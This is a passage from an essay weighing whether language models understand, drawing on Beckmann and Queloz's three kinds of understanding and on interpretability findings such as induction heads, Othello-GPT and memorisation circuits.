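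Defenders who attribute a failure to performance rather than competence should have to identify the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure this way. For letter counting, they could put spaces between the letters so that each has its own token. Looking inside the network can also help. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of syllogisms, and other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the sentences and sometimes override it. A model is less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about apples and fruit. The circuit is independent evidence of competence, and the other mechanisms explain the poor performance.

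#### Models of 2026

Mancoridis and colleagues tested models released by early 2025, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) provides a little evidence of a related mismatch in models of 2026. In one condition, Claude Opus 5 solved a valid problem in 20 cases and accepted a flawed one in 19. These counts don't give a potemkin rate, because the test didn't start from definitions, but they suggest that a model can be good at calculating and still fail to notice that something is wrong with the question.

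### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz give the most developed argument that a network's internal structure can amount to understanding. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the network connects.

| Kind | What the network connects | Mechanism | Main example |
|---|---|---|---|
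| Conceptual | Different descriptions or images of one thing | A feature | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Things and properties that go together in fact | Learned links between features, or a record that the network updates | A bridge's location, or an Othello board |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A circuit, meaning a group of components that carry out one computation | Addition modulo 113 |

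Their account of the second kind explains how a network could store a fact. In a simplified case, the first half of a feed-forward computation combines features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one for the bridge. A threshold then blocks the signal if it is too weak. If the signal passes, the second half adds a feature for being in San Francisco, and later parts of the network can use it. The parameters between the two features are the stored fact. (Real features rarely line up with single neurons, so in practice the link involves many parameters.)

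Beckmann and Queloz don't count every general procedure as principled understanding. Many networks contain an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated sequences. One attention head marks each token with information about the token before it. When "Michael" appears a second time, another head finds the token that followed the first "Michael" and raises its probability, so the model writes "Jordan" again. The procedure works just as well on random tokens. Beckmann and Queloz regard it as a step towards understanding principles, but think it falls short because it doesn't connect facts.

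#### Shallow rules alongside the good mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" in which such mechanisms run in parallel with shallower ones, with little central control, so a model doesn't always rely on them. In Othello-GPT, for instance, some of the shallower components track how far the game has gone and favour moves to the edge of the board near the end, when such moves are common.

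Merullo and colleagues separated some of the mechanisms inside a language model. Small changes to some parameters damage the model's predictions on many different inputs, while changes to others matter only for a few. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and made the model worse at answering questions from memory, but mostly spared logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text. This supports the idea that a single model contains both isolated memories and procedures shared across many inputs.

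Beckmann and Queloz think that people also use shortcuts, but that people can override them and are driven to look for a few principles that explain many facts. They see no comparable drive in language models, and conclude that we should trust the models less than we would a person who gave the same answers.

#### Whether this shows understanding

All three kinds depend on the view that understanding consists in grasping connections. Beckmann and Queloz say that they assume this, and many philosophers who write about understanding agree. But their argument also depends on the claim that a network grasps a connection if it contains a mechanism that embodies that connection, which a sceptic will deny.

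A calculator embodies the principles of arithmetic and applies them to numbers it has never received before. If the right mechanism is enough for principled understanding, the calculator has that understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its principle by compressing many separate examples, whereas an engineer designed the calculator. But suppose an engineer copied the trained network's parameters into a new chip. The chip would compute exactly what the network computes without having learned anything. If the chip understands addition, learning isn't necessary for understanding, and we need another reason to exclude the calculator. If it doesn't, understanding depends on a system's history as well as its mechanisms.

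The defender could reasonably accept that understanding comes in degrees and that a calculator has a tiny amount. Another reasonable reply is to require one system to combine all three kinds across many subjects, so that its grasp of addition is connected with what it represents about prices, ages and train times. This requirement would exclude calculators and the small network, and it might include large language models, depending on how well their mechanisms work together.

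The experiments show that language models have some of the internal organisation that Beckmann and Queloz's account of understanding requires, though this doesn't prove the account itself. The experiments could instead have found only stored strings and word counts, in which case the account would have implied that the models understand nothing.

### What each side has to defend

It is no longer plausible that a language model's probabilities depend only on surface statistics, since that would not easily explain why a model names Sacramento when researchers replace its features for Texas with features for California. A sceptic can make the weaker claim that shallow rules account for most of what models do in everyday use. The evidence so far is compatible with that claim, because researchers have traced only a small part of what large models do, and it may be true of some tasks and false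 of others.

Other sceptics say that understanding requires reference, intention or consciousness. The experiments don't contradict them, but they do have to defend the requirement. Someone who insists on reference should explain why Luke's borrowed name is connected to Peano in the right way and a model's state is not. Someone who insists on intention has to say what a network would need to contain to have an intention. And a sceptic who thinks that understanding must be conscious needs to argue for that view and give a reason to think that language models aren't conscious.

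Defenders have to explain why the right internal organisation is enough for understanding, and how much of it a system needs before it understands more than a thermostat or a calculator does. They also have to show that a model relies on that organisation for the sentence in question. A model might continue "The biopsy was benign" by tracking what the result means for the patient, or by following a rule that "benign" usually precedes good news, and only the first would support their case.
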